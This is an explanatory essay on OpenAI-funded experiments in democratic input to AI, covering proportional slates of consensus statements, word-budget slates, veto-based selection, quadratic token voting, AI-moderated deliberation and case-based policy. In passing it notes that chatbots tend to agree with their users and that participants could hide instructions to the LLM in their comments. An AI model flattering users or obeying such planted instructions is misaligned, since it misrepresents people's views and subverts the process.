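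Only Eve and Finn remain. The second-highest of two ratings is the lower one, so the four statements score 0, 0, 1 and 2. "Chatbots should be respectful" scores highest and takes the last place in the set. Eve would have given the statement about facts a 4, but she is only one of the six people, and it takes two to claim a statement. A good LLM might have found a better compromise for Eve and Finn by writing a fifth statement.

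A short proof shows that this always works. Suppose a group of at least n/k people would all rate some statement a at θ or above. Everyone leaves eventually, so there is a first round in which a member of this group leaves. The whole group is still present when that round starts, so the generative query could choose a, which at least n/k people would rate θ or above. The query picks the statement with the highest rating that at least n/k of the remaining people would all meet or exceed, so at least n/k people must rate the chosen statement θ or above. The people who leave are those who rate it highest, so the group member among them rates it θ or above, and the group has no complaint.

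### What the proof needs from the LLM

The argument fails if the generative query misses the best statement, or if the discriminative query removes the wrong people. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) criticises the method for assuming that an LLM prompted to maximise an objective will do so. The paper instead proposes building fairness into the generation of the text, token by token (a token is a word or part of one).

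The criticism is justified. The 2023 prompt for writing statements did not mention ratings or the number r. It described the participants as falling into subgroups of about equal size, and instructed GPT-4 to pick the most salient view and advocate only for it. This is a sensible way to get a distinct statement, but it is quite different from the query in the proof.

In its simplest form, the generative query also requires information about everyone not yet assigned a statement, which may not fit in a prompt. Fish and colleagues prove that using smaller groups can break the guarantee. Suppose there are 100 people, five statements to choose, and an LLM that can read about at most 16 people at once. Everybody likes one possible statement, and for each set of 16 people there is another that only they like. Whichever 16 people the LLM reads about, their narrow statement looks as good as the popular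 one, so the LLM may return a narrow one every time. Five narrow statements satisfy at most 80 people, leaving at least 20 without a statement they like, even though they all like the popular one.

If the LLM can read the views of roughly 20 people at a time, the guarantee becomes possible again, but the obvious method is to try every set of 20, and there are about 5 × 10²⁰ of them. No shortcut fixes this in general. For a population of 12,000 and ten statements, the paper's lower bound is above 10⁴² generative queries, even if each query can cover 1,500 people.

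These results depend on very strange populations, in which almost any random set of people has a statement that appeals to them and nobody else. Real opinions have more structure. The paper measures this structure with the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of people for which every subset has a statement that appeals to its members and to nobody else in the set. If opinions vary only along three axes, such as social policy, economic policy and religion, and people prefer statements close to their own position, the VC dimension is 4.

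When the VC dimension d is finite, the process can use a random sample of people in each round and still meet the condition with high probability. The required sample size grows roughly in proportion to k⁴(d + log(k/δ)), where k is the number of statements and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. It does not depend on the size of the population. But k⁴ is already 625 for five statements, which suggests samples of thousands of people, so the result shows that sampling can work in principle but is less useful for designing a small survey.

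Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard for high-stakes uses that would not depend on the LLM. Participants would vote on the slate alongside statements written by other participants, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a group with a valid complaint. Neither of the team's trials included this step.

### The trial on chatbot personalisation

For the OpenAI grant, the team surveyed US residents in early November 2023 about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. One sample of 100 people supplied the opinions, and a new sample of 100 judged the result. Both samples were much smaller than the 500 participants in OpenAI's call.

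The survey asked people to invent scenarios, weigh the advantages and drawbacks of a personalised answer, and write rules that every chatbot company would have to follow, emphasising rules that others might not have thought of or might disagree with. People also rated some example statements and explained their ratings. GPT-4 received all these responses when predicting how a person would rate a new statement.

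Each generated statement was at most 50 words long. It began "The most important rule for chatbot personalization is", then gave a single concrete rule, a justification and an example.

The five statements raised three concerns: privacy and data security, users' control over personalisation, and truthfulness. Only one was about truthfulness and the other four covered privacy and control, so someone worried about their data could find much of their view in more than one statement. These concerns don't divide the population, since a chatbot can protect data, offer personalisation settings and tell the truth at the same time.

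Of the 100 people in the second sample, 75 said that a statement on the slate captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". These people had no part in producing the statements, so the result suggests that the first 100 opinions were enough to capture the main concerns of the next 100.

It is weaker as a test of proportional representation. If most people care about privacy, several methods would reveal that, and almost any slate that mentioned privacy would score well. Survey participants were asked for unusual rules, but the ones in the slate were rather familiar. We should expect this when each rule needs the support of about 20 people, though it could also come from a tendency of GPT-4 to write familiar rules.

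### The trial on abortion

In August 2024 the team ran the process again on a subject that does divide people. A later version of the paper reports this trial, in which 100 new participants supplied opinions and another 100 judged the slate. GPT-4o replaced GPT-4, and the rating scale had seven points, from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6).

The team tested the two queries more thoroughly in this version. To check the predictions, they hid one of each participant's five example ratings and had GPT-4o predict it. The average error was 0.93 points. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The order matters most because Process 1 uses the predictions to decide who likes a statement more.

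Writing statements was harder. GPT-4o did not respond well to the number r, and it was poor at spotting which participants could agree with each other. The team therefore used clustering software to group participants. GPT-4o then wrote a statement for each cluster, and the discriminative query chose the best one. In a test with groups of four people, the best of four generated statements beat all four participants' own statements 79% of the time, based on the predicted rating of the least satisfied person. However, GPT-4o made those predictions, so it was in effect evaluating its own statements.

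Three of the five statements on the final slate supported legal abortion as a private decision, in very similar words. One opposed it in most cases. The last rejected abortion as a form of birth control but supported it after rape or incest or when the mother's life is in danger. The balance requirement led to the repetition, because about 60 of the 100 people who supplied opinions favoured a broadly pro-choice example statement, which entitled them to three places.

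The team assigned 20 people from the second sample to each statement, choosing the assignment with the highest average rating. Of the 100 people, 54 said their statement captured their view "exceptionally", 30 said "excellently", and only one chose a rating below "well". This is stronger evidence than the chatbot trial gave, because people disagreed sharply about the subject and each statement had to satisfy a different fifth of the sample.

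The team also tried a simpler method, giving GPT-4o all 100 people's answers and asking for five beliefs in a single prompt. With people matched to statements in the same way, 78 gave theirs one of the top two ratings, compared with 84 for Process 1, and the average rating was 5.15 instead of 5.31. The team then looked for groups whose members would all have been better off with a statement from the other slate. The largest had five members for the Process 1 slate and nine for the single-prompt slate, and a violation would have required 20. Process 1 did better on each measure, but not by much. A team that only wants a decent summary could reasonably use the single prompt. The argument for Process 1 is that it should still work when a single prompt neglects somebody, but one survey isn't enough to test that.

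The two slates also differ in the range of positions they cover, which the averages don't show. For about eight of the people who supplied opinions, the best example statement allowed abortion in the first trimester and restricted it afterwards. These people had no obvious representative on the Process 1 slate. The single-prompt slate included a statement about time limits and one opposing abortion in all cases, so it was less proportional but showed a wider range of positions. Someone designing guidance for a chatbot might prefer that, since a developer can learn from three nearly identical statements how many people hold a view, but very little about its content.

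### What a slate lets through

The slate includes a statement that abortion is "morally wrong and equates to taking a life". The woman whose "Don't do it" became "Religious Adherence" in the moral graph would have recognised her view in it. The statement is a conclusion about what others may do, and it could be included without being turned into a personal value or winning over the other side. Under bridging it would almost certainly have lost, because the people matched to it and those matched to the other side's statements rated each other's views so differently.

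The rule protects small groups much less. To be guaranteed a place on a slate of k statements, a view needs the support of about one person in k, and the team chooses k. If 5% of the population thought it wrong to restrict an assistant's answers, they would not be guaranteed a statement on a slate of five. They would need a slate of 20, which few people would read to the end. A small group may still get a statement if its members share most of their views with others, but that statement will probably leave out the views that set the group apart.

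The rule also gives participants no way to keep a statement out. If a fifth of them united behind an abusive statement about a minority, the condition would entitle them to have it included, and the other four-fifths could not block it. GPT-4o might refuse to write the statement or might soften it, which most people would welcome, but the participants would not have made that decision.

Someone must also decide what the model does when the statements conflict. For example, a girl might ask an assistant whether she should have an abortion when the slate contains both "a woman has the right to choose" and "abortion should be illegal in most cases". The developer could have the assistant follow the view with the most places on the slate, which is effectively majority rule. The assistant could also describe all the views and roughly how common they are, or let users choose which one it follows.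 Depending on the option, the anti-abortion fifth could get anything from nothing to an assistant that shares their view, and the fairness condition doesn't distinguish between these options. A slate is close to finished guidance if the question is "What do Americans think about abortion?", but for most other questions the hardest decision comes after the rule has selected the slate.

A model could assemble a representative set of viewpoints each time it answers. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies this idea, with simulated people as the population. It finds that the method of Fish and colleagues can produce a representative set but doesn't scale well enough to use while a model is answering.

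### Buying words instead of places

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of statements with a total word limit. Each participant in effect gets an equal share of the words, and a group can pool its shares to include a statement. With 80 people and 160 words, each person has two words, so a 30-word statement needs 15 supporters.

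A proportional slate helps small groups. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, 90 words of a 100-word slate must go to the nine and 10 to the one. Five people out of 100 could get five words, enough to put "Don't restrict an assistant's answers" on the slate but not their reasons.

The new procedure starts at the highest rating and searches for a statement that enough people rate that highly, with longer statements needing more people. If it finds one, it adds the statement to the set and removes the people counted towards that requirement. When no such statement remains, it lowers the required rating by one point and searches again.

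Boehmer and colleagues also work out what happens to the guarantee when the LLM makes mistakes. They use four numbers:

- β is the largest error in any predicted rating.
- δ is the number of rating points by which a generated statement may fall short.
- γ is the share of the possible supporters that a generated statement wins.
- μ accounts for the LLM's habit of writing less than the word limit allows.

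The minimum size of a group with a valid complaint is now 1/(γμ) times what it was, and another statement must raise every member's rating by more than 2β + δ points. The prediction error, β, counts twice because it can make the missed statement look worse than it is and the chosen one look better. If β and δ are both 1, γ is 0.8 and μ is 1, a group that needed 20 members now needs 25. Every member must also gain more than three points on a six-point scale, so most disappointed groups would not qualify.

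The paper proves that no procedure can do much better with such an LLM. Its simulations came out far better than the worst case, but the formula alone guarantees little because β has to cover the largest prediction error. In the abortion trial, even the average error was close to one point.

PROSE, short for Proportional Slate Engine, is the working version. It needs only some text from each person, such as a product review, instead of a long survey. Boehmer and colleagues tested it on patients' reviews of birth control and obesity drugs, and on suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, from a discussion on Polis. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 6:

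| Dataset | People | PROSE | PROSE with five statements of any length | Single GPT-4o prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 80 | 3.42 | 3.05 | 2.76 |
| Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | 80 | 3.87 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| Obesity drug | 80 | 3.39 | 3.20 | 2.75 |
| Bowling Green | 41 | 3.54 | 2.76 | 3.06 |

The version with five statements did worse every time, although its slates were two to three times as long. Some people had a very poor match among its statements, so five were apparently too few to cover the opinions in these datasets. The gap for the obesity drug was small enough to be due to chance.

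GPT-4o estimated how patients and Bowling Green residents would rate these slates, and no actual patient or resident rated them. The prompt for these estimates was different from the one inside PROSE and more expensive, and the two prompts agreed only weakly. That makes it less likely that PROSE's slates rated well only because the same estimates were used to build and judge them, but it leaves unclear which prompt, if either, predicted people's ratings accurately. By the same GPT-4o estimates, 5% to 19% of the alternative statements the researchers checked would have given some group a valid complaint. Boehmer and colleagues write that their work should at most inform decisions, and they warn that participants could hide instructions to the LLM in their comments.

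### A veto for every group

Sometimes an assistant needs a single statement rather than a slate. In 2026, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, again including Procaccia, addressed this problem in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. They wanted to replace the voting rule in the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts possible group statements from people's opinions and selects one by vote. Its rule can let a slight majority override everyone else.

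Their proposal uses the proportional veto core, an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981. The core contains every statement that no group of voters can block. A group can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough set of other statements to it, and larger groups need a smaller set. A group with a share t of the voters needs a set containing more than 1 − t + ε of all the statements, where ε is a small allowance for error.

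With 100 equally likely statements, and ignoring the allowance, 30 people out of 100 can block a statement if they all prefer the same 71 others to it. Five people would need to agree on 96 others, so they can block only a statement that all five rank near the bottom. This veto protects any group that forms, whereas Collective Dialogues protected only the groups on its list. But the 5% who objected to restrictions on answers could use it only to block the rules they hated most, not to get their own view selected.

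To find such a statement, software samples statements from an LLM and picks voters at random. One at a time, each voter removes their least favourite of the statements that remain. The last statement left is very likely to be in the core. The number of statements and voters required scales roughly as 1/ε² and does not depend on the size of the population.

Chooi and colleagues compared voting rules using an LLM to simulate 100 voters with different backgrounds. They scored each winning statement by the smallest ε at which no group could block it, so zero is best. On abortion, a veto-based rule averaged 0.0008 and the Habermas machine's rule 0.0108. Plurality voting, which picks the statement with the most first choices, averaged 0.0865, worse than choosing at random (0.0609). This fits the worry that a large minority may strongly dislike a popular statement.

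An LLM that wrote its own common-ground statement did well with the general mix of voters, even when it was given only the topic. With only conservative voters, its score on abortion worsened from 0.0103 to 0.2775, which was worse than a random choice. The LLM could apparently predict fairly well what a typical population would accept, but not what this one would. The veto-based rule corrected for this by asking the voters, even though they were simulated, and its score stayed near zero.

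The veto's weak point is that a group's power depends on what share of the possible statements it prefers, so whoever decides how the LLM generates them also decides how much each group can block. If 90% of the generated statements favour legal abortion, its opponents will struggle to find enough statements that they prefer. Chooi and colleagues say that the method of generating statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. In their experiments, they drew voters at random and generated a statement from each one's point of view, which ties the set of statements to the population.

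*Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the veto from a single winner to a committee by allowing groups to partially veto sets of candidates. A similar rule for slates could give four-fifths of participants some power to block an abusive statement that the other fifth, if united, can now put on the slate. But the majority could also use that power against statements that are merely unpopular, and protecting those is the main reason for having a slate.

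## Inclusive.AI: voting with tokens to show strength of feeling

Inclusive.AI tried to account for strength of feeling as well as group size by giving participants voting tokens to spread over several options. A proportional slate gives groups space according to their size alone. Tanusree Sharma, Yang Wang and Yun Huang of the University of Illinois built the platform with colleagues at Berkeley and Stanford. They meant it mainly for people AI companies rarely consult, such as disabled people and people in the Global South.

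In *Inclusive.AI*, their report on the grant, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues give the example of Be My Eyes, an app through which blind people get help from sighted volunteers. When the company added picture descriptions by GPT-4, it stopped describing the people in the pictures, and blind users protested. Most of the public would hardly have noticed the change, so a vote that weighted everyone equally might well have approved it.

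The team took its voting rules from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members vote with digital tokens recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), DAOs appeal partly because software on the blockchain enforces the group's rules, so members don't have to trust a central authority. Inclusive.AI couldn't borrow this enforcement, because OpenAI's models don't run on a blockchain. *Future of Algorithmic Organization* (2024), a study of DAOs by some of the same researchers, identifies this as the main challenge in applying DAO governance to AI. The 2026 survey found that, as of June that year, people had explored community governance of AI alignment but not put it into practice.

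### From a chat to a ballot

The trial was about how an image generator should handle stereotypes. Participants saw a picture that OpenAI's DALL·E had made from the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO", which doesn't specify either person's gender. A chatbot asked whether they would like the picture presented differently, then asked follow-up questions to clarify their preferences.

They then joined an online forum with other participants. The team supplied topics for anyone unsure how to begin. People disagreed more with one another in the forum than with the chatbot, perhaps because chatbots tend to agree with their users. Many participants accepted stereotypes that matched the statistics. One American pointed out that 86% of nurses are women, but also wanted several images to choose from.

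Finally, they voted on a proposal called "Update Current AI Model", which had four options: keep the current model, use additional information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or add specific flags or tags to requests.

### What a token buys

Participants voted by one of two methods. In weighted voting, each token counted as one vote, and participants could split their tokens however they liked. The team often calls this "ranked" voting in its papers, although participants did not put the options in order.

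In quadratic voting, the number of tokens needed to vote for an option is the square of the number of votes cast for it. One vote takes 1 token, two take 4 and three take 9, so the third vote alone takes 5. Someone with 16 tokens can cast four votes for one option or two votes for each of four options.

Quadratic voting gives people a reason to show how much they care about each option, because each extra vote for the same option takes more tokens than the last. In weighted voting, the last token spent on a favourite counts as much as the first, so someone who wants to influence the result has little reason to back anything else. In quadratic voting, the fourth vote for a favourite takes 7 tokens, while the first vote for a second choice takes only 1. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting*, a page promoting the method, contrasts this with ordinary surveys, which encourage people to "shout" because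 they give up nothing by answering strongly. Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon uses quadratic voting to choose winning civic technology projects, according to Gitcoin's *quadratic voting*.

Sharma's team chose quadratic voting partly because they thought weighted voting put minorities at a disadvantage. It does disadvantage people with few tokens. Suppose five people have 16 tokens each and 20 others have one each. In weighted voting, the five have 80% of the votes. In quadratic voting, each of the five gets four votes by putting all 16 tokens on one option, so together they have 20 votes, the same as the other 20 people combined.

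But if everyone has the same number of tokens, quadratic voting can weaken a small group that feels strongly about one option. Suppose ten people with 16 tokens each vote on five options. Three people put all their tokens on option A, and the other seven split theirs evenly among the other four options.

| Rule | Option A | Each of the other four options |
|---|---|---|
| Count of supporters | 3 | 7 |
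| Quadratic voting | 12 | 14 |
| Weighted voting | 48 | 28 |

Option A wins only under weighted voting. Quadratic voting gives the three single-minded people more influence than a simple count of supporters would, but less than they would have if each token counted as one vote.

### The trial and the winning options

*Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports on 177 participants, of whom 102 came from countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and 75 were blind people living in the United States. The grant report gives 183 participants, and the University of Illinois' project page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, gives 235. Even the highest figure is less than half of the 500 that OpenAI asked for. The team recruited through contacts, Facebook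 and direct messages. About 73% of participants had a degree and half used AI assistants almost daily, so they were probably not typical of the groups they came from.

The system randomly assigned each person to quadratic or weighted voting. In one condition everyone had the same number of tokens, and in the other a fifth of the participants, labelled "early adopters", held 80% of them. The table shows what percentage of their tokens participants gave to each option, on average.

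| Group | Voting method | Tokens | Keep current model | Use more user information | Track preferences | Add flags or tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South | Quadratic | Equal | 16 | 16 | 32 | 26 |
| Global South | Quadratic | 20/80 | 9 | 15 | 34 | 26 |
| Global South | Weighted | Equal | 15 | 25 | 32 | 21 |
| Global South | Weighted | 20/80 | 11 | 28 | 30 | 23 |
| Blind, US | Quadratic | Equal | 12 | 21 | 28 | 33 |
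| Blind, US | Quadratic | 20/80 | 11 | 21 | 32 | 34 |
| Blind, US | Weighted | Equal | 5 | 18 | 36 | 41 |
| Blind, US | Weighted | 20/80 | 11 | 28 | 38 | 22 |

In the grant report, Sharma and colleagues write that different voting arrangements led to different winning options, but the averages give this claim little support. Tracking preferences had the highest average under all four arrangements among Global South participants, and flags or tags had the highest under three of the four among blind participants.

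These averages weight each person equally, so the option with the highest average did not necessarily win the official count when some people had more tokens or when the software took square roots. With equal tokens and weighted voting, the option with the highest average always wins. Under those conditions, tracking won in the Global South group and flags or tags won among blind participants, so the groups differed even under the same voting rules.

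The voting method affected how people in the Global South group split their tokens. Under quadratic voting, they gave about 11 percentage points less to the option of using more user information. A difference in the overall split as large as the one found would occur only about 2% of the time if the method had no effect. Among blind participants, the method had no clear effect. The paper describes the effect of unequal token allocations on their choices as significant, but the corresponding probability is 8%, above the usual 5% cutoff.

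All of these comparisons are harder to interpret because each voting condition had its own forum. A persuasive post could have swayed people in one condition but not the others, and with only 18 to 27 people per condition in each group, this could easily be mistaken for an effect of the voting rule. Counting the same ballots by both methods would be a cleaner test of whether the rule changes the winner.

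Sharma, Potter and colleagues later used the same platform to ask 114 Americans how an AI model should improve its account of a clip from a 2020 presidential debate (*Aligning AI with Public Values*, 2024). "Provide more specific facts" received the highest average share of people's tokens in all four conditions, between 33% and 43%.

### Did people find quadratic voting fairer?

OpenAI summarised the project as finding that people see voting methods as more democratic and fair when the methods show strength of feeling and give everyone an equal say. The results in the 2026 paper support the part about an equal say fairly well. Participants with equal tokens were less worried about unexpected outcomes, by almost a full point on a five-point scale, and rated the process 0.28 points higher for electoral democracy.

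The trial could not test the effect of letting people show strength of feeling, because weighted and quadratic voting both allow it and there was no group in which each person had one vote. The 2026 paper also states that quadratic voting gave marginalised people significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have, which the trial could not test for the same reason.

The team did compare quadratic with weighted voting, and the results were mixed. Participants rated quadratic voting 0.39 points higher for fairness, but about 0.2 points lower for participatory democracy and for civil liberties. The team compared the methods on 13 survey questions and ten democracy scores, so we would expect about one difference to pass the 5% significance threshold by chance. The paper also describes quadratic voting as better at maintaining order, but the coefficient is negative, so it's unclear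 which method did better on that measure.

The best evidence for quadratic voting comes from combining it with equal tokens. Its advantage in making people feel that the method included their voice was about 0.6 points larger when tokens were equal, and this result is less likely to be due to chance. In the later study, though, quadratic voting with equal tokens had the lowest average rating of the four arrangements (3.89 out of 5), and quadratic voting with unequal tokens had the highest (4.17). Equal tokens did better on other questions in that study, especially those on political equality.

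These ratings give a developer some indication of which process people might accept. They don't show that quadratic voting protected a minority from a bad decision, and because each participant used only one method, none could compare the methods directly.

### Options that nobody could vote for

Tokens show how much a person prefers one option to the others on the ballot, but not how much that person cares about the ballot compared with everyone else. A blind user who depends on image descriptions at work and someone with a mild interest in the subject could both put all their tokens on tags, and with equal tokens they would have the same number of votes. The thriller fans in the film club, who hardly cared, would also have spent all their tokens on thrillers. To separate strong feelings from mild ones, each person would need a single budget to spend across several decisions, so that those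 who cared little about images could save their tokens for something else.

The ballot also gave people no way to vote against an option. Some participants worried about misuse of their personal data, but any who objected strongly to tracking could only back the other three options, which would look the same as mildly preferring them. Collective Dialogues would have recorded the objection as disagreement, which could have held tracking back if enough people in one listed group shared it.

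Several ideas from the discussions did not appear on the ballot. Participants asked for a choice of several images, control over parts of a picture, and an explanation of why it looked as it did. Any of these might have beaten the four listed options, but participants could not spend tokens on them. According to Sharma and colleagues, the options came from participants' discussions, but participants could not add their own proposals. Similarly, people who thought it wrong to restrict an assistant's answers could have spent tokens on that view only if the team had listed it.

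The later study shows how much the people who write a ballot can change it. Sharma and colleagues first took options from the research literature, including one called "Advanced Modality Integration Technique". After a pilot with 20 people, they replaced these with plainer options such as "Provide more specific facts". The new options were clearly better, but they still did not include one participant's suggestion of marking false claims in red and true ones in green.

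The team plans to let users, policymakers and regulators write proposals, with informal polls before the formal vote. It also suggests a "Challenge this Response" button in tools such as ChatGPT, so that users could dispute an answer, discuss it and vote on improvements. This would give participants much more control over what is voted on, but somebody would still have to decide which of the many complaints deserved a vote.

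### Split wallets and traded votes

Because each extra vote takes more tokens than the last, quadratic voting rewards people who pretend to be several voters. Snapshot's *Voting types*, the guide to the voting software the team used, gives an example in which Alice puts 9 tokens on option A, while Bob, Maria and John put 4, 1 and 1 on option B. Alice gets three votes and the others get a total of four, so B wins although Alice has most of the tokens. But if she splits her tokens among nine accounts, she gets nine votes and wins.

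Checking identities is the standard response to false accounts, and the grant report suggests using biometrics or identity documents. This would make such accounts much harder to create, but it could also exclude people who have no documents or don't want to hand over biometric data. That is a serious drawback for a platform meant to reach underserved groups.

Real people can get a similar advantage by trading votes. Suppose two people have 16 tokens each, and one cares only about option A while the other cares only about option B. If each puts all 16 tokens on their own option, each option gets √16 votes, or 4. If each instead puts 8 tokens on A and 8 on B, each option gets 2 × √8 votes, or about 5.7, which is over 40% more.

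A secret ballot makes such deals riskier, because neither person can check that the other kept the bargain. Secrecy conflicts with the public record of votes that makes a blockchain attractive, although the team mentions encrypted DAOs as a possible solution. In the grant report, Sharma and colleagues add that software could prevent trading if language models simulated the voters. The models would then vote in people's place, so the result would depend on how well they predicted people's votes.

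In November 2023 the team applied for funding to test "plural" quadratic voting (Gitcoin, *InclusiveAI*, 2023). Such methods generally give less weight to agreement among people with close social ties, so friends gain less from trading. They could also reduce the influence of blind users who know one another through organisations and agree because they have the same problem with an app.

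## Deliberation at Scale, Rappler and Case Law: rewriting texts and judging cases

Inclusive.AI's participants could discuss anything in the forum but could spend tokens only on the four options the team had listed. Discussion had a more direct effect in Deliberation at Scale and in the project run by Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, because the proposals came out of the conversations. In Case Law for AI Policy, people judged and rewrote example questions that a user might ask an AI system, guided by distinctions that experts had drawn up.

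### Deliberation at Scale: agreeing on a video call

A mostly Dutch consortium built Deliberation at Scale and later renamed it Common Ground. According to Participedia's *Dembrane* (2024), the Eindhoven start-up Dembrane led the effort to form the consortium, which included the Sortition Foundation, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies with randomly chosen members.

A web app matched people for small video calls with an AI moderator. In OpenAI's transcript of the demo day, Jorim Theuns of Dembrane said the team wanted large-scale deliberation to stay open-ended and conversational. The attendee's notes in *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* list four stages: participants should feel safe, become informed, deliberate and reach a consensus. They also mention a search for "that's right", apparently a wording that people recognise as what they were trying to say. The team had not yet decided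 whether to give participants background material.

The third and last test had 449 participants, slightly fewer than the 500 in OpenAI's call. Innovation Origins' *What did OpenAI think of it?* quotes the results from a post by team member CeesJan Mol. Participants gave 6,835 opinions on 602 statements, most of which they had written themselves. Mol counted 226 on which the team could "confidently say that people agreed".

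That is 38% of the statements, with an average of about 11 opinions on each. The calls were small, so many statements probably went to more than one group. Eleven opinions is still a small sample. If 65% of the public supports a statement, there is about a one-in-five chance that at least nine of 11 randomly chosen people will support it. The participants had also just talked to each other, so their opinions were less independent than those of strangers answering a survey. Some of the 226 statements may therefore have had much less support among the public than on the calls.

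### Positions that nobody held at the start

Discussion can produce a new option. Suppose three people on a call discuss whether an assistant should comfort a grieving user. One says yes, one says no because a machine can't care about anybody, and one says that only a trained counsellor should do it. If they vote on these positions, each position gets one vote. After talking, all three might support an option that none of them started with, in which the assistant may comfort the user as long as it makes clear that it is a machine and offers to help find a counsellor.

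The agreement then has to be summarised in a sentence. If the summary reads "AI may support grieving users", it leaves out both conditions, and the person who first said no may let it pass because the call is nearly over. Another group that receives the sentence won't have heard the conversation, so its members may agree to something quite different.

The best evidence that rewriting helps comes from the Habermas machine, the AI mediator whose voting rule Chooi and colleagues wanted to replace. It revises its draft statements after participants criticise them. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that, in a study with 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. Their views also moved closer together. According to a passage Pearce quotes in *What if everybody argued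 at the same time?*, this did not happen when people exchanged views without a mediator.

So drafting and revising a text seems to achieve something that talking alone does not. But with the Habermas machine, everyone is asked to write an opinion and a criticism, while on a video call a person has to speak up and others have to respond. One participant in the last Common Ground test wasn't sure the others could see their answers, because nobody replied. Another complained that people had left mid-discussion.

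Democracy Technologies describes a separate video platform, built at Stanford, on which an AI moderator nudges quieter members to contribute and administrators can see how long each person has spoken. This gives shy participants a chance to talk, but the group can still ignore what they say, and an objection that gets no reply doesn't affect the text. In a poll, a shy participant's "disagree" would count as much as anyone else's.

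Dembrane has since moved towards recording discussions. KSE Bridge's *An AI assistant for group discussions* (2026) describes a test of Dembrane's current tool at a Deliberative Democracy Lab in Ukraine. The tool puts a group's main points, disagreements and priorities on one screen, and the organisers found that the results became more nuanced the more often people returned to it during the discussion. Using an AI summary this way seems better than presenting it at the end, since participants can still correct it. Listing disagreements also preserves views that a search for consensus would drop.

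### Rappler: from speech to policy ideas

Rappler wanted people in the Global South to have a say in global AI policy. Its journalists had seen social media companies fail to deal with disinformation in countries like theirs, partly because the companies had too few staff who understood local concerns.

The team ran spoken focus groups with a human moderator, in person or online. It transcribed them with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software, and then used an LLM to draw policy ideas from the transcripts. It also ran typed focus groups in a chat room called aiDialogue, which Rappler (2023) launched that September. ChatGPT moderated these under the name "Rai", asking follow-up questions, summarising the discussion and suggesting rules for AI systems.

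By 19 October 2023 the team had held 15 consultations, four of which combined human and AI moderation. Rappler reports that these produced 95 initial policy ideas, about six per session, and takes this as a sign that LLMs can turn many people's spoken and written views into proposals. The number is weak evidence of that, because an LLM will write as many ideas as it is told to. It would be more useful to know how many of the 95 the participants recognised as their own.

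According to the attendee's notes from the demo day, Rappler planned to follow the focus groups with a participatory survey and a round of policy refinement. One challenge listed in the notes was measuring how far the ideas supported or contradicted one another. Without such a step, a project like this can generate candidate items but has no rule for combining them. Two groups could ask for opposite things, and both requests would appear among the 95 ideas.

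The composition of the groups makes this more likely. Rappler put people with shared demographics together in small private groups, partly so that it could trace each policy idea back to what participants had said. People may well speak more freely among others like themselves, but fishermen in one room and students in another can't work out a compromise, so whoever merges the results has to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* adds the usual objections that focus groups are too small to be representative and that group dynamics can bias what people say.

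### What Whisper got wrong

Whisper had trouble with Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, three major languages of the Philippines. In a later article on the grants, Rappler writes that some of Whisper's errors significantly altered the meaning of participants' views. In Tagalog, "dapat" means "should" and "hindi dapat" means "should not", so missing the word "hindi" would reverse a participant's view of what AI should do.

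A transcription error is worse than a badly worded statement on Polis. Other Polis users can vote against the statement, and its author can see it and write another, but the LLM treats the faulty transcript as what the person said. Tracing a policy idea back to the transcript won't reveal the mistake, because the two will match. To find it, somebody has to listen to the recording again or read the summary back to the speaker.

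The errors also affected some participants more than others. Rappler offered spoken sessions so that people who were less comfortable with technology could take part, and these were the sessions that depended on Whisper. Words typed to Rai in fluent English were recorded exactly, but a participant who explained the same view aloud in Hiligaynon might have had it reversed. These human-moderated sessions had the less reliable record, yet more participants found them engaging, meaningful and trustworthy, and said they felt heard in them.

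A human transcriber who speaks the language would fix most of this, and the cost would be modest for 15 sessions but not for 15,000. Rappler similarly recommended bringing in human experts to add detail to the proposals themselves, because LLMs were poor at writing enforceable rules.

Rappler has continued to use the method. In DW Akademie's *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI*, a Rappler interviewee describes local governments that consulted their constituents with the tool and then drew up local policies. Local governments can act on such input directly, whereas participants in the OpenAI trial had no guarantee that the company would act on theirs. Rappler also sells AI-powered market research based on the same work.

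### Case Law: one question and its variants

The Case Law team asked people to judge particular situations instead of agreeing on general statements. Quan Ze (Jim) Chen, Kevin Feng, Inyoung Cheong and Amy X. Zhang of the University of Washington worked on it with King Xia, an attorney. In a talk that OpenAI published in April 2024, Feng explained why, using the example of a rule that a model should "consider both sides" of controversial political issues. He imagined a Canadian asking how the Green Party's position on carbon emissions compares with those of the New Democrats, Liberals and Conservatives. The rule needs rewriting because this question has four sides. A vote on the general rule might never have revealed the problem, because people can support the rule without thinking of a case like this.

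The team tested its process on legal advice, as Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Case Repositories*. The team started with 33 "seed" cases, many of them questions posted to Reddit's legal advice forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of users across the United States asked what the company's legal strategy should be. The games were free, but the company sold extras inside them, ran advertisements, and collected and sold user data.

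An assistant could respond in many ways, and the team reduced them to five types:

- It warns that the question may violate the content policy.
- It declines to answer and recommends a professional.
- It gives general advice without specific facts.
- It gives a detailed answer that cites particular laws.
- It asks a follow-up question, such as whether the game is mainly for children.

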